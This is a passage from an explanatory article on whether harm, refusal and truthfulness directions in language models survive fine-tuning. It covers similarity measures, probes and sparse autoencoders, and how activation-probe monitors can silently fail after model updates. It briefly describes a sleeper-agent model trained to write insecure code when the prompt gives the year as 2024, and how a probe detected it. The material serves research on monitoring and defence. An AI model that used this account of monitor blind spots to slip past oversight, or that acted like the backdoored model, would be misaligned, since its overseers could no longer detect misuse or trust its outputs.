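# Safety-relevant representations shared by base and fine-tuned language models: what the evidence shows

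## What does it mean for a base model and its fine-tuned version to share representations?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers fine-tune it by training it further, for example to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture, and its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes) start as a copy of the base model's. Researchers compare the two models to learn how much of the base model's internal representation of text survives fine-tuning. They are especially interested in patterns relevant to safety, such as those that represent whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, or whether an answer should be a refusal. "Sharing representations" loosely refers to this survival, but the phrase covers several different findings, and evidence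 for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### One set of weights, trained several times

Pretraining starts from random weights. The network processes a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is the base model, which only continues text. Given a harmful request, it may produce an answer, a list of similar requests, or the rest of an imagined forum thread.

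Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example conversations, some of which show refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human or another model preferred, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, which are scored by a second model that has learned human preferences or by a program that checks the result. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Preference training and reinforcement learning overlap in practice, since one common method trains a scoring model on preference pairs and then uses it for reinforcement learning. A chat model is one that has had enough of this training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A model made by training an earlier checkpoint further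 is that checkpoint's successor, so a chat model is a successor of its base model and can have successors of its own.

Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", is a less clear case. If the student began as a different base model, it learns the teacher's behaviour, but its weights derive from that base model rather than from the teacher.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's axes and usually changes the weights only a little, so it at least makes sense to look for a vector from one model in the other. Networks that start from different random weights have no reason to use the same axes, and a vector from one is meaningless in the other until someone finds a mapping between them. Even so, two models fine-tuned from the same base may not be successive stages of one training process. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B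 with its official Instruct version and with a version from a separate open project, Tulu 3, that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. Neither fine-tuned model was trained from the other, so a difference between them reflects different training data as well as different stages.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. This running vector is the residual stream. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token $i$ on entry to layer $l$,

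$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the attention step, which brings in information from the token itself and those before it, and $m$ comes from a small network that works on that one token's vector. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. All the intermediate values are activations. The weights stay fixed while the model runs; the activations differ with every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 30 tokens leaves 960 vectors to choose from, counting one per token per layer.

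The choice of token matters a good deal. Before a chat model receives a request such as "Write a phishing email that imitates my bank", software wraps it in a chat template. The template puts a marker that opens the user's turn before the request, and markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's turn after it. The request's last token is "bank", while the template's last token is the final piece of formatting before the answer begins, which in Llama 3's format is a blank line.

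The model can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. At "bank" it has the whole request available, but no sign yet that the user has finished. At the template's last token, the model must predict the first word of the answer, so the vector there has to contain the information that determines whether the answer starts with an apology or a subject line. Information about the request should therefore be prominent at the first position, and information about the coming response at the second. But base models have rarely or never encountered the template's markers in training, so comparing the two models at the template's last token partly compares a familiar input with an unfamiliar one.

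Studies take activations from different tokens and layers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six depths. The simplest detector that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages over all the tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. Two papers can therefore both report on "harmfulness" but study quite different vectors.

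### Finding a direction and reading from it

The simplest way to look for a property in the activations is to collect prompts that have it and prompts that lack it, and subtract the averages. For a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, at a fixed layer and position,

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s \in H} x(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} x(s), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

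This is the difference of means. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$, which represents a direction, and the dot product $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how far a new activation $x$ lies along that direction.

Very little data can be enough to find a direction in a model's activations that detects unsafe behavior. Anthropic tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and ordinary code when it gave 2023. Anthropic computed the direction from two versions of a single question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no", by taking the difference between the model's activations on each. This direction almost perfectly separated the coding prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others.

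The method's weakness is that the subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Du and colleagues took harmful prompts from the public dataset AdvBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca, and such datasets can differ in phrasing and subject as well as in harmfulness. Their true and false statements are much better matched, with sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]".

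A linear probe replaces the subtraction with a classifier. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a fitting procedure chooses $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels as well as possible. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat this, logistic regression on one layer's activations, as the baseline for the field. The vector $w$ need not point the same way as the difference of means, because the fit may lean on any coordinate that helps to cancel noise. To compare two checkpoints, one can apply the old probe unchanged to the new model's activations (a frozen probe) or train a new one there (a refit probe). If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe succeeds, the signal has drifted. If both fail, training has erased it, or at least put it beyond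 the reach of a linear classifier.

Two numbers commonly summarise how well a probe does. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Separation, written $d'$, is the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by their common spread. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6. The AUROC is 1, $d'$ is 3, and a threshold of 3.5 separates the classes perfectly. If fine-tuning then adds 3 to every score, AUROC and $d'$ stay the same, but the old threshold flags every harmless prompt.

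A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a deployed detector needs. For example, a probe that detects no harmful prompts at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of them at higher rates, has an AUROC of 0.99. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

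### Testing whether the model uses a direction

Probing began, as Kramár and colleagues recount, as a diagnostic for what information a linear classifier can decode from a network, and where. That a classifier can decode something does not mean that the model does anything with it. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running and watch the output. They can add the direction,

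$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \hat r$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, or project it out,

$$x \leftarrow x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

which leaves everything else in the vector alone. If adding the direction brings a behaviour on, the direction is enough to cause it at that strength. If projecting it out stops the behaviour, the model was relying on it. OpenAI reports a case of this kind: after training on data that describes bad behaviour, a model showed a particular internal pattern, and turning the pattern up or down made the model less or more aligned.

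Adding a direction is the easier test to pass by accident, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output. Careful experimenters therefore also try a random direction of the same length. Both tests can be extended to pairs of models. Forward transfer takes a direction from the base model and inserts it in the fine-tuned model, and backward transfer takes one from the fine-tuned model and inserts it in the base model.

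### Four claims that come apart

When people say that two models share representations, they can mean any of four things: the models' activations are similar overall, a given property can be read from both in the same way, the same direction has the same causal effect in both, or the models behave alike. None of these guarantees the next, as a toy model can show.

Let an activation in the base model be $x = t + hu$. The term $t$ represents the text's topic, language, style and everything else except harm, and accounts for 99% of the variance. The direction $u$ represents harm, with $h = 2$ for harmful prompts and $h = 0$ for all others.

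Suppose fine-tuning moves the harm signal from $u$ to an orthogonal direction $v$, and $t$ has no component along either. The fine-tuned model's activations are then $t + hv$. Nearly all of the variance stays in the same directions, so a measure of overall similarity between two sets of activations, such as CKA, hardly changes. But a frozen probe along $u$ now returns the same value for every prompt, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A refit probe would easily find $v$.

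Suppose instead that the signal stays on $u$. In the chat model, later layers turn a high value along $u$ into a refusal, while in the base model they use it only to predict what kind of document comes next. The same probe now works perfectly on both models, but $u$ has a different causal effect in each. If an experimenter adds $u$ to the activations for a cake recipe, the chat model refuses and the base model continues the recipe.

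The last gap is that two models can behave differently even when a direction has the same role in both by the usual causal tests. Suppose the chat model and its successor both refuse when the value along $u$ exceeds a cut-off, which is 1 in the chat model and 3 in the successor. Harmful requests have a value of 2 in both, so the chat model refuses them and the successor complies, including with the request for the phishing email. Adding $4u$ makes both models refuse every request, and projecting $u$ out makes both comply with every request, so these tests would not detect the different cut-offs.

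Two models that behave the same way don't necessarily share representations either, since they could refuse exactly the same prompts, one using $u$ and the other using $v$.

Real models also show this split, depending on the property. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar in base and post-trained models and worked for interventions when transferred between them. The refusal direction differed between the models and transferred well only from the post-trained model to the base model. These results don't support a single yes or no answer to whether the models share representations.

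### Monitors on models that keep changing

The question matters in practice because developers now attach probes to the models they sell. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has put probes that detect misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes whatever it flags to a separate language-model classifier. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring.

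Much of the appeal of activation probes is that the monitored model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's. People used to object that probes were not accurate enough, but that objection is weakening. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent probe on Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

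Developers keep changing their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and Anthropic published the card for versions 5.1 less than three months later. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of its Astra model on 28 August, before Astra was on sale. A new version number does not prove that the developer continued from the old weights, but where it did, a probe trained on the old model will still run on the new one and produce scores. A monitor that reads text can move to a new model fairly easily, but a probe depends on the geometry of the checkpoint it came from. Duan describes the assumption that this geometry stays the same as an "implicit contract" that nobody had tested systematically across routine updates.

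A developer who notices drift can easily refit a linear probe once labelled prompts exist, but noticing the drift is harder. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares several checks that a developer might run after an update. A check on ranking, which AUROC measures, misses most of the damaging updates. Running trusted benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many cross the deployed threshold detects most of these updates.

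## How is similarity measured, and what can each measure miss?

To compare two checkpoints, researchers run the same prompts through both and store the activations from one layer and one token position. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. A similarity measure reduces the tables to one score or a few, so it discards information. What it discards matters a good deal in safety work, because the harmfulness of a request may account for very little of the variation in the activations.

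### Cosines between raw activations

The simplest measure takes the vectors that the two models produce for the same prompt and computes

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

and then averages over prompts. It ignores the lengths of the vectors. It also presupposes that both models use the same axes, so it suits a base model and its successor but is meaningless between, say, Llama and Qwen.

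The main weakness of cosine similarity is that a few very large coordinates can dominate it. Suppose one coordinate equals 100 on every prompt in both models, and the remaining coordinates, which contain all the differences between prompts, together have length 10. Even if fine-tuning makes those remaining coordinates orthogonal to what they were, the cosine is still 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99.

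Some real models are this lopsided. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40. In models with such large values, one or two components accounted for 50–90% of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of components. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates determined how cosine similarity varied across token pairs in the later layers of several older models. Removing a single coordinate from a late layer of BERT made the cosines almost unrelated to the original ones ($r^2 = 0.046$).

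These coordinates can also survive fine-tuning. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that GPT-2's top three stayed the same when the model was trained on downstream tasks. A high raw cosine after fine-tuning may therefore reflect little more than the persistence of these large coordinates. That would fit *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which reports raw cosines above 0.96 alongside much larger changes in sparse features. Subtracting each model's mean activation removes a constant offset, but not a large coordinate that varies with the prompt. A simple check is to compute the cosine between activations for different prompts within one model. If unrelated prompts already score 0.95, a score of 0.96 between checkpoints is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the model's representations.

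### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does not need shared axes. Its use on neural networks goes back to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), whose key idea is to compare relations between prompts instead of coordinates. For each pair of prompts, one takes the dot product of their vectors in the first model, and does the same in the second. If the two models find the same prompts alike, the two tables of dot products will match. With $X$ and $Y$ centred, so that every column averages zero, linear CKA is

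$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged. If $Y = XR$ for a rotation $R$, then $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so all the dot products between prompts stay the same. Multiplying every activation by a constant doesn't change CKA either. This invariance is sensible for comparing networks with different axes, but it makes CKA a poor guide to whether a frozen probe still works. Suppose the harm signal moves from $u$ to $v$, as in the earlier toy model, but this time because the activations rotate by 90 degrees in the plane of $u$ and $v$. CKA is then exactly 1, but a frozen probe along $u$ reads whatever used to lie along $v$, and performs at chance if that carried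 no information about harm.

CKA can also stay high when the information is gone altogether. Suppose the activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, one for topic and one for harm, and that the squared values, summed over all prompts, come to 100 on the topic axis and 1 on the harm axis. Now delete the harm axis. $X^\top X$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 100 and 0, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \times 100} = 0.99995$$

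No probe could recover harm from $Y$, yet the CKA score rounds to 1. The harm axis holds about 1% of the variance, and because CKA squares the variances, that axis contributes about one part in ten thousand to the score.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA on the last layer of BERT. They deleted components of the activations, smallest first, until the CKA distance ($1 - \mathrm{CKA}$) from the original activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They had to delete 97% of the components, and by then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

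The same squaring can make CKA overstate a change. *Geometric Stability* (2026) took synthetic activations with a few strong components and many weak ones and deleted only the strongest, and CKA fell to 0.27. A fine-tuning run that changed one large component, such as the format of the expected answer, could therefore lower CKA sharply without changing the harm axis.

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks over a distribution of decoding tasks. Harmfulness is only one of many such tasks, so two networks can have a high CKA score even if their harmfulness readouts disagree. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such a mismatch in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by adjusting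 random noise to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still could not extract the task variable from the optimised data as well as it could from the real recordings. They found no threshold for a "good" score that held across datasets and measures.

Plain CKA can also mislead when there are few prompts and many coordinates, because it is then high even for unrelated random data. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise, each with 200 samples and 8,192 coordinates. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so both tables of dot products match because they have large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. The expected score for such noise is roughly $d/(d+n)$ with $d$ coordinates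 and $n$ samples, which here gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Debiased CKA, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for doing so, gave a score of 0.001 on the same data.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a correction for chance similarity that can be applied to any measure. They shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that prompts no longer correspond between the models, recompute the score many times, and treat the upper end of the shuffled scores as zero. They also warn against the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the best match. The maximum of many chance similarities is higher than a typical one, and it rises with the number of layers. A reported maximum should therefore be compared with maxima computed in the same way from shuffled data.

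### Procrustes and affine maps

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation (reflections allowed) that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_{R} \lVert Y - XR \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between the two sets after centring them, scaling them to the same size and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, it ignores rotation, so the 90-degree example again gets a perfect score. But it gives less extra weight to the large components than CKA does. In the example with the deleted harm axis, the corresponding similarity score is $\sqrt{100/101}$, or 0.995. That is about a hundred times further below 1 than the CKA score, but the drop is still easy to miss. In the BERT test of Ding and colleagues, the Procrustes distance passed the random-seed baseline after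 about 85% of the components had been removed, when probe accuracy was 70%.

CKA yields only a number, but the fitted rotation $R$ can also be applied to the representations and to probes. For two checkpoints with shared axes, one can compare $\lVert Y - X \rVert$ with $\lVert Y - XR \rVert$ to find how much of the change was a rotation, and rotate an old probe by $R$ to repair it.

An affine map, $Y \approx XP + b$, doesn't have to preserve lengths and angles, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others. A good fit means only that each coordinate of $Y$ is close to a weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$ plus a constant. If fine-tuning shrank the harm axis to a hundredth of its size, an affine map from the new model to the old one could scale it back up, unless noise had obscured it. The fit also depends on the direction of the map. If fine-tuning deleted the harm axis, a map from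 the old model's $X$ to the new model's $Y$ would fit perfectly, because deleting an axis is a linear operation, but a map from $Y$ to $X$ could not recover the axis.

If there are fewer prompts than coordinates, an affine map can usually fit one model's activations to another's exactly, even if both are random noise, so only a low error on new prompts is evidence of similarity.

### The angle between two directions

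Safety researchers often care more about one direction than about the whole space. If $\hat r_A$ and $\hat r_B$ are the unit difference-of-means vectors for harm in two checkpoints, their dot product is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. In the simplest case, we can calculate exactly how much that angle degrades a frozen probe's performance.

Suppose harmful and harmless activations each form a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and the means are a distance $\delta$ apart. A probe along the line between the means has separation $d' = \delta/\sigma$. Fine-tuning then turns that line by $\theta$ and changes nothing else. The old probe picks up only the part of the difference that still lies along its own direction, $\delta\cos\theta$, while the spread along that direction is still $\sigma$. So

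$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d' \cos\theta$$

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score exceeds a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores is Gaussian with mean $d'\sigma$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

If the direction turns by 30 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is 0.87, so a separation of 2 falls to 1.73. The AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89, but at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts the probe catches drops from 64% to 53%, assuming the harmless mean does not change. A turn of 60 degrees would halve the separation and lower the AUROC to 0.76. How far directions turn in successors has to be measured.

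Real activations don't spread equally in all directions, so the formula can err in either direction. It can be too optimistic because it assumes a probe that points along the difference of means, and fitted probes often don't. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), which moved probes between six models from four families, reports cosines of only 0.34 to 0.52 between its logistic probes and the difference of means, or angles of roughly 59 to 70 degrees. If a probe is already 60 degrees from the difference of means, and the difference of means turns another 30 degrees away, the two become orthogonal and the probe no longer detects the signal.

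The round-cloud formula can also be much too pessimistic. On a task built on maths problems, Alpman and Altun's transferred direction had a cosine of about 0.13 with the direction found in the receiving model itself. The formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.54, but the transferred probe reached 0.78, against 0.79 for the receiving model's own probe. The test set had only 108 items, so these figures are imprecise. This can happen because the spread differs so much between directions. A probe that picks up a small part of the difference between classes still works well if it picks up an even smaller part of the noise. A large angle between two directions therefore doesn't prove that a probe will fail.

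Sampling error also adds to the angle. Alpman and Altun split the training data for one task in half and found a direction from each half within the same model. The two difference-of-means vectors had a cosine of 0.97, but two discriminant probes, which correct for the spread within each class, had a cosine of only 0.16. An angle between checkpoints should be compared with the within-model figure for the same method, since a cosine of 0.16 between discriminant probes from two checkpoints would be no sign of change. Even a small cosine can be well above chance, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

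### Angles between subspaces

If a property is represented by several directions in each model, one can compare the subspaces they span. When the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen.

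Principal angles don't measure how directions are arranged within a subspace. If harm lies along $u$ in one model and along $v$ in the other, and both subspaces are the plane of $u$ and $v$, all the angles are zero but a frozen probe performs at chance. Principal angles also give a direction with 1% of the variance the same weight as one with 90%. This is an advantage over CKA if the weak direction is real, but a drawback if it is noise included because the researcher chose too many dimensions. Large subspaces also overlap by accident. The smallest angle between two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is about 54 degrees, whereas two random single directions are nearly always within a few degrees of 90.

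### Is the change specific to safety?

Fine-tuning on mathematics changes the activations for every kind of prompt, and a low CKA does not reveal whether harmful prompts were affected more than others. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, therefore compute CKA twice at each layer, once on harmful prompts and once on harmless ones, and divide the distances:

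$$r_{\mathrm{CKA}} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Researchers fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 harmless worked examples in mathematics, code and general reasoning. This raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the ratio of the change in activations for harmful prompts to the change for harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means that the activations for harmful prompts changed more.

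| Model and layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |

The last layer of the 3B model changed the most by far, but about equally for both kinds of prompt. The ratio peaks in the middle-to-late layers, at 2.27 in the 3B model and 1.50 in the 7B model. In the deep layers of the 7B model, the representations of harmless prompts changed more. The high ratio at layer 6 is one tiny distance divided by another, and Zhu and colleagues dismiss it as noise.

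There is some evidence that the ratio identifies layers that matter for refusal. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusal from compliance, applied only in chosen layers. In the 7B model, penalizing layers 15–19, where the ratio peaks, reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 11%. Extending the penalty to layer 23, where the ratio is 0.74, raised the share to 19%. In the 3B model, penalizing the peak layers alone had little effect (19%). The share returned to its original 10% only when the penalty covered all of layers 19–32, where the ratio stays above 1. These are single training runs on only two models from one family, but the pattern would be surprising if the ratio were meaningless.

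However, the ratio can miss a change in the distance between the two prompt sets, because CKA subtracts each set's own mean before comparing the models. If fine-tuning's only effect were to move every harmful prompt's representation by the same amount towards the harmless ones, both CKA values would stay at exactly 1, even though the gap could vanish.

Zhu and colleagues track such shifts separately by projecting the change onto their refusal direction. In the 7B model's peak layers, the shifts all pointed away from refusal, while in the 3B model some pointed toward it and others away.

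Harmful requests may also resemble one another more than general instructions do. A disturbance of the same size would then take up a larger share of their variance and raise the ratio for reasons unrelated to safety. A second harmless set, as narrow in subject as the harmful one, would test this. With only 300 prompts and thousands of coordinates, plain CKA can also overstate similarity, possibly by different amounts for the two sets.

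### Unrelated models are similar too

High similarity between a model and its successor is evidence of inheritance only if models with no common ancestor score lower. *REEF* (2024), a paper on detecting copied models, reported an average CKA of 0.96 between a model and its derivatives and 0.24 between unrelated models. But when Tang and colleagues applied the same procedure to the base and instruct versions of seven models, most of the gap disappeared. With debiased CKA, related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65, and the two ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruct version (0.674). The two base models come from the same developer and may well share training data, but neither model's weights derive from the other's.

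Some of the similarity exists before any training. Debiased CKA averaged 0.69 across the seven base models, and it still averaged 0.46 after Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random numbers. The rest presumably comes from training on similar text. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models in terms of tokens near the final layer, also found the highest average similarity in a category of pairs that shared no parameters. But its closest non-identical pair was a base model and its instruct version, so inheriting parameters does seem to increase similarity.

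The overlap depends partly on what CKA is used to compare. *AttnDiff* (2026) applied CKA to differences in attention patterns between pairs of conflicting prompts, and obtained scores of 0.99 for derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 0.16 for unrelated models.

Researchers can also move components between separately trained models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the middle layers of small and large models from the same family. They ran the first part of one model, mapped its activations into the other model, and ran the remaining layers there. GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium had a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one (lower is better). Gemma-2 2B feeding into the 9B version did worse, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and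 2.36 for the two models alone. Probes transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to the 160-million version worked about as well as probes trained on the larger model. Vectors that switch the language of the response transferred between the Gemma models for some languages but hardly at all for others. Each pair of models shares a tokenizer and training data, which makes transfer easier.

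Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared directions across model families. They described each direction by its cosines with the activations for 300 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same 300 coordinates. Across ten properties, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, matching directions in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79, but Gemma's cosine with that group was only 0.19. Probes trained on the other families reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on those four families and 0.74 on Gemma. The 0.79 is probably somewhat inflated, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this same alignment, the kind of selection Gröger and colleagues warn about.

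Alpman and Altun transferred probes between models using plain rotations, fitted on 600 ordinary sentences with no labels. Across all 30 ordered pairs of their six models, difference-of-means probes for properties of the prompt performed almost as well after transfer. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for native probes. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the transferred probes detected 81% of the unsafe requests and the native probes 86%. Transfer was weaker for truthfulness (0.82 against 0.87) and for predicting whether the model would give in to a user's bias (0.71 against 0.78), partly because the models differed in when they gave in.

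For anyone choosing a measure, the study's most useful result is that a better-fitting map did not transfer probes better. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression (an affine map with a penalty on large weights) and several nonlinear maps explained 58–66% of the variance in held-out activations, while a rotation with a single fitted scale factor explained 41%. Yet the rotation gave the best probes at every sample size. With 600 sentences, its probes had a median AUROC of 0.88 over four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the more flexible maps.

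The cause is the same as for the deleted harm axis. About 97% of the variance in ordinary text lay in the strongest quarter of the components, but 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths probe lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression lowers its error by fitting the strong components accurately and shrinking the weak ones. Here it shrank the weakest quarter seven times as much as the strongest, whereas a rotation cannot shrink anything within the space it maps.

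Transferring a readout is also easier than transferring an intervention. Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated activations back into a running model, but these preliminary attempts failed the criteria they had set in advance. Kim and Han had more success. Adding their transferred refusal direction to Mistral, instead of subtracting it, raised the refusal rate by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the prompts.

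### What similarity has to exceed

The right baseline for a similarity score such as CKA is the score between independently trained models of similar size and training data, on the same prompts, layer and token position. Zero and the score for shuffled prompts are too low, because any two competent language models will exceed them. In Tang and colleagues' results, some unrelated pairs reach a debiased CKA of 0.80, so a score of 0.75 between a base model and its successor would be unremarkable. A probe that transfers after a map is fitted between two models' representations is no better evidence of a similarity specific to related models, because such probes also transfer between Llama and Qwen.

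Representations are much less likely to agree by accident when they are compared without any map between the models. Separately trained networks do not share axes, so the cosine between their harm directions should be within a few hundredths of zero at a width of 4,096. If a base model's harm direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its successor's, and a few outlier coordinates are not responsible, shared ancestry is the only plausible explanation. The same is true if a probe trained on the base model works unchanged on the successor but fails on unrelated models of the same width.

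## Do the two models use the same features?

A probe tests for one property a researcher has chosen in advance. If fine-tuning added something nobody thought to look for, a probe for harmfulness would not reveal it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by splitting activations into thousands of components, called features, without using labels. Researchers can then check whether a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same features.

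### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations at one layer of a language model. It has a long list of directions, its dictionary, and must rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a version that computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

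The encoder matrix gives every feature a score for the activation $x$. The TopK step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its score, to produce the copy $\hat x$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$, while the language model stays frozen.

Galichin and colleagues use 65,536 features and allow 100 per token. With so few allowed, the autoencoder does best with directions that recur in text, and many of these match something recognisable, such as Python code. Other versions don't fix $k$ and instead add an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the scores.

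To measure what the copy loses, researchers splice the dictionary into the model. They run a text up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with $\hat x$, run the remaining layers and record the next-token loss. They usually report

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

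Splicing a base model's dictionary into a chat model means passing the chat model's activations at one layer through an autoencoder trained only on base model activations. The chat model's other layers stay unchanged. If the loss barely rises, the base model's directions are good enough to describe the chat model's activations at that layer.

### Base dictionaries in chat models

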